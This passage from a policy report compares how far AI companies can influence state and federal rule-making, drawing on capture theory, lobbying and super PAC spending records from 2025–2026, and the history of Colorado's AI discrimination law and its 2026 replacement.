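| The rich organise less well across the whole country | Local | A smaller share of them pay into the national lobby |
| Each district has a dominant party, but the parties are evenly matched nationally | Local | The lobby gives more to a party that is likely to win |
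| Districts are alike, but their loyalties shift independently | National | Local results are less certain, so the lobby gives less to the leading party |
| Parties can move campaign money between districts | National, except in comparison with the most unequal districts | Parties spend where the most voters are uninformed |
| The parties share power in a national coalition | Local, in most districts | The coalition compromises between the two parties' policies |

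Bardhan and Mookherjee concluded that theory cannot settle which level of government is easier to capture. They mention little evidence. One study of a schooling programme in Bangladesh, for example, found that local governments made fewer mistakes than the national government about who should benefit. The abstract of their longer version, *Relative Capture of Local and Central Governments* (1999), adds that decentralisation tends to raise capture in districts with high inequality and lower it in districts with low inequality. A claim about "the states" may therefore be right on average but wrong for some states.

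The model also leaves out organised opposition to the lobby, any threat by the lobby to leave, and every means of influence except campaign money. The lobby doesn't supply expertise or write bills, the methods that Hertel-Fernandez found most useful in poorly staffed legislatures.

### What studies of state regulation found

The best evidence on state regulation compares states with each other, so it can show whether an industry influences states, but not whether it influences them more than it influences Congress.

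In *State Regulation* (2003), Teske summarised ten statistical studies of major regulated industries across the fifty states and found that capture did not explain most areas of regulation. Interest groups usually faced opposition, which left officials room to make their own decisions. Teske also described state legislatures and attorneys general stepping in when federal regulators relaxed enforcement.

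With electric utilities, industry money does seem to have mattered. A 1935 federal law banned many utility companies from donating company funds to federal, state or local political campaigns. Congress repealed it in 2005, which allowed those companies to donate company funds in 30 states. The other 20 had their own bans. In *Power Play*, Van Orden (2023) used this difference as a natural experiment, comparing changes in outcomes between the two groups of states so that a nationwide trend would not distort the result.

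He studied the return on shareholders' investment that a state commission allows a utility to earn, which largely determines the utility's profits. No single figure is correct. In one California case, the utility asked for 12%, a consumer advocate proposed 8.49%, and the commission allowed 10.25%. After the repeal, commissions in the 30 states allowed returns 0.4 percentage points higher than those in the other 20, which was worth about $4 million a year to each utility. Donations per utility more than doubled, rising by about $46,000 a year.

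The pattern also fits the idea that politicians passed on the pressure. Returns rose significantly in states with no limit on company donations and less in states with a cap. They also rose more where the legislature helped choose the commissioners. But $4 million in return for $46,000 is surprisingly good, and it is hard to see why utilities would not have given far more. The repeal also set off a wave of mergers, which could have affected returns, but the result held when Van Orden compared companies with the same owner in different states.

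Evidence about utilities may not apply to other industries. Van Orden cites a 2021 study in which Fouirnaies and Fowler found that insurance companies gained nothing from state regulators when states relaxed their donation rules. Utilities may be a special case because one small commission decides most of their income.

Teske's findings and Van Orden's are compatible. Consumer advocates oppose utilities in many rate cases, so no one side controls the result, but money can still shift the result by a fraction of a point. In the terms used earlier, this is influence, though a court or a voter might not call it capture.

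Anzia goes further and argues that interest groups probably have more influence below the federal level. Besides weaker competition, she points out that party loyalty and ideology constrain officials less on many state and local issues. City politics is mostly about land and services, and most local elections are non-partisan. She lists several studies that compared states or cities, and each found some influence. But she argues that such comparisons are better at detecting influence than studies of Congress. If so, researchers would find more influence in the states even if the true amount were the same at both levels.

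### When a national rule satisfies more states

Moore and Giovinazzo instead assume that an interest group is equally strong at both levels and ask whether voters still do better under one of them.

In this model, each state's voters prefer either policy A or policy B, and an interest group prefers B everywhere. In some states the group is strong enough to override the voters. If it controls a state's legislature, it also controls that state's votes in Congress. A state counts as satisfied when its voters' preferred policy is in force.

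Suppose voters in 90% of states prefer policy A, and an interest group that wants policy B is strong enough to get it in 40% of states. Suppose also that the group's strongholds are equally common among states that prefer A and states that prefer B. If each state decides for itself, 54% of states adopt A, and 36% get B against their voters' wishes. The remaining 10% wanted B and get it, so 64% of states are satisfied. If Congress decides, the 54% outvote the rest, and A becomes national policy even in the states where the group was strong. That satisfies 90% of states. Moore and Giovinazzo call this difference of 26 percentage points the distortion gap.

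The result reverses if the group is strong in 80% of states. Only 18% would then vote for A, so B becomes national policy and satisfies 10% of states, compared with 28% if each state decided for itself. With no strong groups, state decisions satisfy every state. A national rule does better only when voters in more than three-quarters of states disagree with the group and the group is strong in some states but fewer than half.

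In the model, the national decision is between A and B. In practice Congress can also do nothing, which in Moore and Giovinazzo's setup leaves the decision with the states. An industry that could cause deadlock but not pass its own bill would therefore leave the state-by-state result in place, with 64% of states satisfied in the first example.

### What each argument predicts for AI

Most of the leading US AI developers have their headquarters in California but sell to customers in every state. Deployers, such as employers, banks and hospitals, are based in every state. The arguments about capture therefore lead to different predictions for rules on developers than for rules on deployers.

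A state with no large AI developer can regulate developers at little cost to its own residents, since most of the burden falls on companies elsewhere. If local jobs matter to legislators, developers should have more influence in California than in any other state, while deployers should be able to find local allies anywhere. A law covering developers and deployers would then be harder to pass and keep than one aimed only at the largest developers.

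A company's threat to leave a state should work better for data centres than for AI models. A company that has not started building a data centre can choose among many states and make them compete for the project. A company that sells hiring software can't avoid a state's law on it by moving its offices. It could stop selling there, but it would lose those customers, so that threat is most believable in states with small markets.

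However, data centres also give neighbours a strong reason to organise. Swire argued that fights over unpopular sites reverse the usual pattern, because the people harmed live close together and know they are affected. If he is right, AI companies should have less influence over the location of a data centre than over the wording of a technical law, even in the same county. The companies might then do better by asking the state to override the local decision.

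If legislators' lack of staff matters most, industry drafts should spread fastest through part-time legislatures and matter less in California and New York, which have two of the most professional ones. In 1995, legislators in those states introduced 41 and 37 ALEC bills respectively, among the highest numbers in the country, but both states were among those that enacted the fewest. Powell's argument, by contrast, suggests that campaign money has its greatest effect in those two states. Both her view and Hertel-Fernandez's could be tested by looking for copied wording in smaller states and large political donations in bigger ones.

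Bardhan and Mookherjee's conditions also give mixed predictions. Madison's point that interests organise better locally applies poorly to AI developers, because a few large companies can coordinate nationally and have little presence in most states, but it applies better to deployers. Voters' lack of information should help both groups at state level, at least on technical bills. National parties' advantage from moving money between districts may no longer be unique to national politics, since a super PAC can also move money between state races. California and New York both lean heavily towards one party, which in the model makes the likely winner a better investment, although competitive primaries could restore some uncertainty.

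A developer usually offers the same model across the country, and may find it simplest to follow the strictest large state's rules everywhere. It could then fight bills in many states, defeat most of them, and still have to change its conduct because of one law in California. Companies are therefore likely to concentrate on a few large states, accept a second state's law more readily if it matches the first, and want a federal ceiling on state rules more than almost any other rule.

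If one state's law does change a company's conduct everywhere, the distortion gap also shrinks. In the example above, a single state that adopted A would in effect bring it to all the others. Voters in the 36% of states where the group had defeated them would then get what they wanted, bringing the share of satisfied states to 90% without any action by Congress. The 10% of states whose voters preferred B would have a law made by legislators those voters cannot vote out.

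## What the industry spends at each level

The available spending records are consistent with AI companies concentrating on a few large states, but the records are much better for the federal government and California than for New York State, Colorado, New York City or the EU. Governments also require lobbyists to disclose different things, so similar totals may count different activities.

### Washington

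Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, worked on AI that year (Moore, *AI Boom on K Street*, 2026).

Some of the $130 million came from outside the big technology companies. According to Moore, eleven of them spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on all subjects. Even if all of that had concerned AI, roughly a fifth of the total would have come from other clients. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists working on AI, more than any other organisation. Microsoft had 63, Meta 55 and Intuit, which sells tax and accounting software, 51.

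These AI totals are estimates because a company that lobbies the federal government reports one quarterly sum for all subjects. Meta reported $26.29 million for 2025, and nobody outside the company knows how much of it concerned AI rather than taxes or children's online safety. Analysts also have to decide how to count a contract that covers several subjects. Adding up reports can count money twice, since a lobbying firm reports what its client paid and the client includes the same payment in its own total.

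In 2026 the growth in federal lobbying spending came mostly from AI developers. *Big Tech is spending $226,000 a day on lobbying Congress* (Munis, 2026) reports that between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 to $1.56 million and OpenAI's from $560,000 to $1.02 million, while Meta's fell by about $900,000 to $7.1 million. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Google and Microsoft spent roughly $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of the year, about as much as in earlier years.

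In the newest filings, which cover July to September, Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying, still the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier and 23% more than in the previous quarter, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group.

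Both counts show that spending rose, but they differ on the total. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic spent $3.17 million on lobbying in the second quarter and that Anthropic alone had passed Nvidia. That would make the three companies' total at most about $5.1 million, but POGO's percentage implies about $6.1 million. The two sources may have treated payments to outside firms differently.

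### Sacramento

Major AI and cryptocurrency companies spent more than $39 million to influence California politics in 2025, according to CalMatters' *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics*. This total covers a much broader range of spending than the federal lobbying figure, including political contributions and donations to charities at officials' request. Meta spent nearly $30 million of it, including a single $20 million transfer to a political committee it had just created.

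On lobbying alone, Meta spent at least $4.6 million, by far its highest total since it began lobbying in Sacramento in 2010. Google spent more than $3.5 million, down from $10 million in 2024, when it was fighting AI regulation and a bill to fund journalism. Anthropic spent just over $200,000 and OpenAI about $155,000. Fossil fuel companies, long among the state's biggest spenders, put almost $34 million into lobbying and $5.3 million into campaigns in 2025, an overall total nearly equal to the tech industry's.

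California companies report which bills they lobbied on and how much they spent in total, but not how much they spent on each bill, so the filings don't show what Google paid to fight any one AI bill. It can also be hard to tell which company is behind a campaign. In 2025 Google emailed small businesses urging them to oppose AB 566, a privacy bill, but the petition against it carried the name of the Connected Commerce Council, which Google helps fund. The bill's author, Josh Lowenthal, learned of Google's role from a reporter, according to The Markup (2025).

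Companies also give money to charities at the request of public officials. California calls these "behested payments" and requires officials to report the larger ones, but doesn't limit their size. Meta made 34 such payments in 2025, worth $1,245,000, at the request of Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators of both parties. That is more than a quarter of what it spent on lobbying. Google made one, of $10,000, at the request of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, the state's safety law for frontier developers.

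Newsom's spokesman told CalMatters that these donations do not influence the governor or any state decision. A charity payment is weak evidence of influence over a bill. For example, Wiener carried SB 53 through the legislature in the same year that Google made the donation he had requested. But the payments give a company a reason for friendly contact with an official, and a count of lobbying alone would not include them.

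### Albany, Denver and New York City

Several large technology companies have increased their spending on AI lobbying in New York State since 2023, and Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025). Anthropic's timing fits with the RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul was then considering. There appears to be no published total for the industry's lobbying spending in Albany.

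Colorado's records are more useful for counting lobbyists than for measuring spending. About 150 lobbyists worked on the state's 2025 AI bill, but no published figure shows what their clients paid them for it. New York's City Clerk runs a lobbying register, but nobody seems to have published a total for AI lobbying from it. A low public figure for city lobbying may therefore mean only that no one has added up the filings.

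### Brussels

Businesses spend at least €381.7 million ($443 million) a year lobbying the EU institutions, 7.8% more than in the previous count. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, published this figure in June 2026. *From potato chips to silicon chips* (Hürriyet Daily News) dates the spending to 2026, while *Ausgaben für Lobbyarbeit in der EU stark gestiegen* (Eydlin, 2026) dates it to 2025. Organisations on the EU register usually report for their last completed financial year, so 2025 is probably right.

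The count covers every industry, so the total isn't directly comparable with the $130 million in Washington, though technology and finance companies spent the most. A fairer American comparison would be all federal lobbying, which costs several billion dollars a year. According to AFP's *Record lobby cash shapes EU pro-business agenda, campaigners say* (2026), campaigners link the record spending to the EU's recent turn towards business. The two did coincide, but the EU also had other reasons to ease its rules, including worries about slow growth.

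Brussels, unlike Washington, publishes a list of many of the meetings that senior officials and members of the European Parliament hold with lobbyists. The Financial Times used these lists to count meetings since the 2024 European election. Andersen (2026), in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU*, reported that Google and its subsidiaries had 302, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, each more than any single European company. Kitson (2026), in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*, took the analysis to mean that American companies have more influence than European ones. But meetings measure access, not influence, and a company may need more of them because officials are less sympathetic to it.

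Disclosure rules in the six places differ in ways that affect any comparison:

| Place | How often lobbyists report | What the reports leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | Every three months | Spending on each subject; most advertising that urges voters to contact Congress; people who lobby for less than a fifth of their working time |
| Sacramento | Every three months | Spending on each bill |
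| Albany | Every two months | How a client's spending divides between AI and other subjects |
| Denver | Every month | Spending on each bill, although lobbyists do name the bills and the side they took |
| New York City | Every two months | How a client's spending divides between AI and other subjects |
| Brussels | Once a year | Exact sums, since organisations choose a range; lobbying of national governments at home, although their ministers vote on EU laws |

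### Spending per legislator

Meta spent almost six times as much on federal lobbying in 2025 as on lobbying in California, but Congress has 535 voting members and California's legislature has 120. Dividing each total by the number of legislators gives a rough idea of how much lobbying the average member faces.

| Company | California, 2025 | Per state legislator | Federal, 2025 | Per member of Congress |
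|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $4.6 million | $38,000 | $26.29 million | $49,000 |
| Alphabet (Google's parent) | $3.5 million | $29,000 | About $13 million | $24,000 |

Per legislator, Meta spent somewhat more in Washington and Alphabet somewhat more in Sacramento. The result depends on the year and on whether spending is divided by legislators or residents. Google spent $10 million in California in 2024, or about $83,000 per legislator, more than three times what Alphabet spent per member of Congress in 2025. Per resident, both companies spent more in California. Meta spent about 12 cents per Californian and 8 cents per American, and Alphabet about 9 cents and 4 cents.

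The calculation weakens one explanation for why states might resist the industry better, namely that companies give them less attention. Meta and Google treat California's legislators as about as important as members of Congress. The calculation is much less informative about AI lobbying, because the totals at both levels cover every subject. If all of Meta's California lobbying but only half of its federal lobbying concerned AI, Meta would have spent $38,000 on AI per state legislator and about $25,000 per member of Congress, reversing the ranking.

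The totals also include money that companies spent to lobby agencies and the executive branch, not just legislators. An average hides how unevenly companies lobby, because a lobbyist will spend far more time on a committee chair than on a new member of the minority party.

California isn't representative of other states either. If Meta spent $38,000 on each of the country's 7,386 state legislators, its state lobbying would cost more than $280 million a year, over ten times its federal total. Meta must spend far less per legislator in most states, though nobody appears to have added up its state spending.

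The specialised AI developers spend differently from Meta and Google. In 2025 Anthropic spent about $1,700 per California legislator and OpenAI about $1,300. In just the first half of 2026 they spent about $6,600 and $4,100 per member of Congress. The periods differ, and both companies' budgets were growing fast, but the gap is large. Macey's argument about the cost of fifty campaigns would predict this pattern for a small company with a new lobbying operation.

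### Congressional races

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). Most of this money came from two rival networks, Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. By April, it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

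In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores. Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the RAISE Act, was running for Congress in Manhattan's 12th District. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He came second in the June Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

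Neither network has much reason to be pleased with this result. The candidate Leading the Future opposed lost, but voters chose another supporter of AI safety. Public First spent nearly twice as much as its rival and lost. Bores might also have lost if neither network had spent anything.

Leading the Future may not have cared most about who won the seat, however. According to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026), the group opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for a stricter RAISE Act than the one Hochul signed, and it supported the weaker final law. Other state legislators could see that pushing for a similar bill might draw the same opposition. Catherine Bracy, founder of TechEquity, a non-profit group that favours AI regulation, told CalMatters that big war chests have "a chilling effect on all the other legislators", including those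 who never face the advertising.

If Bracy is right, money that counts as federal election spending also buys influence in state capitals. She has a stake in the claim and nobody has measured the effect, but researchers could test it by checking whether state legislators with ambitions for Congress introduced fewer AI bills after June 2026.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The most its affiliates spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Sledge calculated that by late October, only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Some of his interviewees thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was.

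Spending on safe seats produces high win rates. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future supported had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to compete. The crypto industry's super PAC, Fairshake, later boasted of winning 86 of its 93 races, but it won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones (White, 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). The side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to finish (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Most of that money came from crypto.

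Spending on candidates who are sure to win can still be useful. A new member of Congress knows who paid for the advertising, so the money may buy access or keep an ally loyal even if it doesn't affect who wins the seat.

These totals would be much larger if they included Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI along with carmaking and rocket businesses. He spent $474 million on the midterms, according to Barrett (2026), in *Elon Musk's record $474 million election bet backfires in Texas*. That is six times what all the AI super PACs spent. But Musk has many political aims besides AI, so adding his money to theirs would be a poor way to measure who tried to shape AI rules.

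### State races

Meta has put its election money into state races. It planned to spend $65 million through its own super PACs, which support candidates in several states. An unsigned online tracker, *AI PAC Independent Expenditures* (2026), had recorded only $1.6 million in spending by two of Meta's state committees by 6 March.

In California, a person can give a legislative candidate at most $5,900 per election, but that limit doesn't apply to outside groups. *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026) reports that outside spending on legislative races had passed $128 million by 29 October 2026, compared with $74.2 million in 2022. Technology interests supplied at least 20% of contributions to these outside groups and helped fund five of the ten biggest spenders.

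Wolffe (2026) reported in *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* that Silicon Valley companies and investors spent at least $50 million on these races. Grow California, a committee whose main donors are the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen and the venture capitalist Tim Draper, spent $24 million. California Leads, funded mostly by Meta and Google, spent $17 million. Adding the $50 million to the $39 million for 2025 would count some money twice, because Meta and Google each gave California Leads $5 million in 2025 and the committee still held most of it in December.

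Both groups supported moderate Democrats against more left-wing ones, and almost all of their candidates won. At least nine business-backed Democrats will join the legislature. One is Mark Pulido, who ran in the 67th Assembly District against the labour leader Ada Briceño, also a Democrat. Briceño had the state party's endorsement and was well ahead in her own polling in April. Interest groups then spent $9.2 million attacking her and promoting Pulido before the June primary, most of it from Airbnb, Meta, Google and Larsen. Pulido's own campaign spent $600,000. Two card rooms (gambling businesses) spent $500,000 to help Briceño.

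Briceño told Wolffe that Pulido "made it past the primary because of the $10 million". She lost, so she has reason to blame money, and the polling came from her own campaign. But a large effect is plausible, because outside groups spent about 15 times as much as Pulido did himself, in a race that few voters would otherwise have followed closely.

After the primary, observers had disagreed about how well the tech money had done. Smith (2026), in *Tech Bet Big on California*, called the industry the night's clear loser. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San Jose, had failed in the governor's race despite support from wealthy technology donors. Madden (2026), in *Silicon Valley spent big in California's primary election*, found the results mixed, because tech-friendly candidates had done better in legislative and local races. The November results strengthened Madden's reading. The money did badly in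 a race that voters heard a lot about and well in races they heard little about. Bardhan and Mookherjee's model predicts roughly this pattern when voters lack information.

These results are not enough to show that tech money works in states and fails in Congress. Democrats had a strong year in 2026. The California groups mostly backed Democrats, many of them against other Democrats, while the best-known losing candidates backed by the AI super PACs were Republicans. Some of the nine winners may also have been favourites already. A fair test would separate safe from competitive races in California, as White did for federal ones.

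The amounts per seat were similar when cryptocurrency money is counted at both levels. California's $50 million, which includes cryptocurrency investors, comes to $500,000 for each of the 100 legislative seats on the ballot. The federal total with crypto was $250 million, or about $530,000 for each of the roughly 470 congressional seats up for election. Without crypto, the federal figure is the AI super PACs' $79 million, or about $170,000 a seat. The same sum should have more effect in a state Assembly race than in a US Senate race, where candidates raise tens of millions of dollars.

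The public records of California's state races have gaps too. The state campaign finance regulator's lists of top contributors, updated in November, include only committees that raised at least $1 million (FPPC, 2026). Smaller committees appear in a separate database, where readers have to look up each filing.

### Money for stricter rules

Groups that want more regulation have far less money for lobbying than the companies they oppose. TechEquity spent nearly $200,000 on state issue advocacy in California in 2025, about as much as Anthropic spent on lobbying there and less than a twentieth of what Meta spent. Of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in Washington, 91 were companies or business groups.

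The gap is smaller in elections. Public First told CNBC that it had raised $80 million by the end of June. Other groups on its side are much smaller. In July, Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC with support from tech workers, had nearly $400,000, while Leading the Future had about $31 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). In California's legislative races, unions and other interests also put in large sums, and technology money was a minority of the total.

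Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". That fairly describes the imbalance in lobbying but not the Bores race, where the larger sum supported the candidate who wanted stricter rules. Unlike TechEquity, Public First has a frontier developer as its best-known donor, so the fight over Bores was largely one part of the industry against another. The two networks in that fight disagree mainly about whether federal law should override state laws, and even Public First would accept an override as part of a comprehensive federal law.

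Anthropic's money is also hard to classify. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, on condition that the group not use the money for elections. The group can still spend other donations on politics instead of public education. Public First Action doesn't disclose its donors, but this gift is public because Anthropic announced it.

The Campaign Legal Center, an ethics group, has complained to the Federal Election Commission that American Mission and Think Big, two super PACs affiliated with Leading the Future, are improperly hiding who makes their advertisements and sends their messages to voters (Bloomberg Government, *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says*, 2026). According to the complaint, each sent more than 90% of its spending, over $10 million in total in the first months of 2026, to two Delaware companies with mail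 centres as their official addresses.

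## Colorado: a broad AI law replaced before it took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI law, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, never took effect. Legislators postponed it in August 2025 and replaced it in May 2026, less than seven weeks before its new start date. Companies lobbied against it throughout and appear to have won, but it is hard to judge how much their lobbying contributed, because within a month of the law's passage the governor, the attorney general and the law's sponsor had all promised to change it.

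### A law signed on a promise to change it

SB 24-205 grew out of a bipartisan group of about 30 state legislators convened by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Colorado First State Law to Adopt Consumer AI Protections*. It aimed to stop algorithmic discrimination, in which an AI system treats people worse because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. It covered "high-risk" systems, those that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care, and required their developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination.

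The Consumer Technology Association and other trade groups urged Governor Jared Polis to reject the bill, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024). Polis, a Democrat who had founded internet companies before entering politics, signed it on 17 May 2024 "with reservations". He asked industry leaders and others to help "fine tune the provisions" before the law was due to take effect on 1 February 2026.

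A week later, business groups accepted the invitation in a joint letter, AFSA's *SB24-205, Industry Concerns* (2024), telling Polis that legislators had left the "overwhelming majority" of their concerns unaddressed. In June, Polis, Attorney General Phil Weiser and Robert Rodriguez, the Senate majority leader and the law's chief sponsor, published a letter promising to address some of the complaints. Bloomberg Law's *Colorado Senate Delays AI Bias Law After Overhaul Talks Fail* (2025) describes the governor's signature as part of a bargain for a later revision.

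### Two failed rewrites and a delay

The revision took two years. In the 2025 regular session, a rewrite (SB 25-318) and a last-minute attempt to postpone the law both failed, according to KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers abandon special session effort to tweak AI law* (2025). Polis then called a special session for 21 August, mainly to close a $750 million budget gap, but he also put the AI law on the agenda.

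That session, more than 100 companies and groups hired roughly 150 lobbyists to work on AI in a legislature of 100 members. Their goals differed. Simon, in *Colorado's AI Act*, counted four competing bills, and IAPP's *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session* noted that some participants hoped the law would disappear.

By the evening of Sunday 24 August, Rodriguez thought he had a deal. It would have simplified the disclosures required of companies, let people correct information about themselves, and changed how developers and deployers shared liability, according to Alamosa Citizen's *Colorado special session leads to further delay of state's AI law*. Route Fifty's *Colorado delays implementing first-in-the-nation AI law* (2025) identifies joint liability for discrimination as the disputed term. Joint liability usually means that an injured person can collect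 the whole sum from any defendant. If a court awarded a rejected job applicant $100,000 and the employer was bankrupt, the software maker could owe all of it, even if only 10% to blame.

Technology companies would not accept that. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software makers, said the deal "fell short". The Colorado Chamber of Commerce, which also represents local businesses, called the liability provision "harmful", so opposition extended beyond developers. The next day Rodriguez cut his bill, SB 25B-4, so that it only changed the law's effective date. The Colorado Sun (2025) reported that Julie Gonzales, a Democratic senator who voted for it, told colleagues they had witnessed "the stunning brunt of AI leverage".

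Polis signed the delay on 28 August, moving the start date to 30 June 2026. According to Stateside's *Colorado Special Session Takeaways*, most of the opposition in the final votes came from a small group of Democrats who did not want to wait. One of them was Representative Brianna Titone, who had co-sponsored the original law.

### The lawsuit and the replacement

Polis convened a work group to try again. On 17 March 2026, the group published a proposed replacement built around transparency and notice, according to Law and the Workplace's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation* (2026).

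On 9 April, xAI sued Weiser in federal court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* lists six constitutional claims, based on free speech, limits on state interference with interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI argued that the law would force developers to promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the law's definition of discrimination exempted efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

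The US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. It argued that Colorado violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice unintentionally harms one group more than another. The department said companies would have to take race and sex into account to prevent such effects.

On the day the federal government joined the case, Weiser, xAI and the Justice Department asked the court to suspend both the case and enforcement of the law. The law firm Proskauer quotes their motion, in which Weiser promised not to write rules until the legislative session ended and not to enforce the law, or any replacement, until the rules were finished. The court agreed on 27 April.

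Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on 1 May, with twelve days left in the session. It passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, and Polis signed it on 14 May. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and Titone and several Republicans also put their names to it. James Coleman, the Senate president and the other lead sponsor, called it "reasonable for businesses to comply with", according to Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

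### What changed between the two laws

The new law covers roughly the same decisions as the old one but requires much less of companies before any harm occurs. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* lists the duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the controversial parts that legislators dropped. The table compares the 2024 law with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

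| Provision | 2024 law | 2026 law | Change for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination | No such duty; existing discrimination law still applies | Much easier |
| Impact assessments | Deployers must run a risk programme and assess each high-risk system every year | None, but companies must keep compliance records for three years | Much easier |
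| Notice | Deployers must tell people that they use the system | The same, though a prominent public notice or link is enough | Slightly easier |
| Explanation after a bad outcome | The main reasons for the decision and the system's part in it | Within 30 days, a description of the decision, the tool's role in it and how to ask for more | Easier |
| Human review | An appeal to a person where technically feasible | Review by a trained person who can override the decision, where "commercially reasonable" | Mixed |
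| Liability | The attorney general enforces the duty of care | Developers and deployers can both be liable in discrimination suits, each according to its fault | Mixed |
| Exemptions | Insurers, some banks, some federally approved tools and federal contractors; small deployers escape some duties | Insurers, most health-care organisations and federally regulated medical devices | Better for hospitals, worse for banks |
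| Penalties | Up to $20,000 per violation, with a defence for companies that find and fix their own problems | Up to $20,000 per violation, with 60 days to fix most violations until 2030 | Easier |

Suppose an employer's software gives low scores to applicants with a speech impairment. The 2024 law would have required the employer and the software maker to look for that problem in advance, and the attorney general could have acted if they had been careless. Under the 2026 law, nobody has to test the tool for bias. A rejected applicant learns that a tool played a part in the decision and may be able to have a person reconsider it. If the software discriminated against her, she must rely on older discrimination law, and she may not be able to find out that it did.

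The 2026 law also requires a weaker explanation. The 2024 law required the deployer to give its main reasons for turning someone down. The new one requires it to describe the tool's role and tell the person how to request the tool's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. A job applicant could receive all this information and still not know why she was rejected.

It is harder to judge whether the change to human review favors industry. The new law's "commercially reasonable" standard gives a company more room to refuse a review than the old "technically feasible" standard did, since a review can be feasible but too expensive. But the new law is stricter about what counts as a review. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and may not simply default to the tool's output.

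Some changes also went against business. The 2024 law treated a bank as compliant if its regulators already examined its AI under equivalent standards. The 2026 law has no such exemption, although a lender can use its federal credit notice if that notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Companies working on certain federal contracts lost their exemption too. A proposal that circulated before the bill was introduced would have given companies 90 days to fix violations, according to the National Law Review, but the final law gives them 60.

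The 2026 law bans some contract terms, which hurts mainly developers and benefits deployers. Without the ban, a large developer might have required its customers to pay any discrimination damages that a court assigned to the developer. The law voids such terms unless the customer used the tool in a way the developer never intended and the developer had met its own disclosure duties.

Small businesses lost their special exemption on paper, but it had covered mainly the risk programmes and assessments that no longer exist.

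Only the attorney general could enforce the 2024 law, and the same is true of its replacement. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the new law would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. That budget is a better indication of how much enforcement legislators expected than the maximum fine is.

### Did the 2025 delay save the law or sink it?

In 2025 it was reasonable to see the delay as a success for the law's supporters. Simon argued that it was "still standing". Efforts to gut it had failed, and the five-month delay its supporters accepted was only two months longer than the one they had already offered. Rodriguez and Gonzales emphasised instead that technology companies had wrecked an agreement that would have put real liability on them.

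The 2026 replacement showed that optimism about the law's prospects was wrong. The duty of care and the assessments were central to the 2024 law, and the delay gave its opponents another session to remove them. Term limits also required Rodriguez to leave the legislature after 2026, so that year was his last chance to write the replacement himself.

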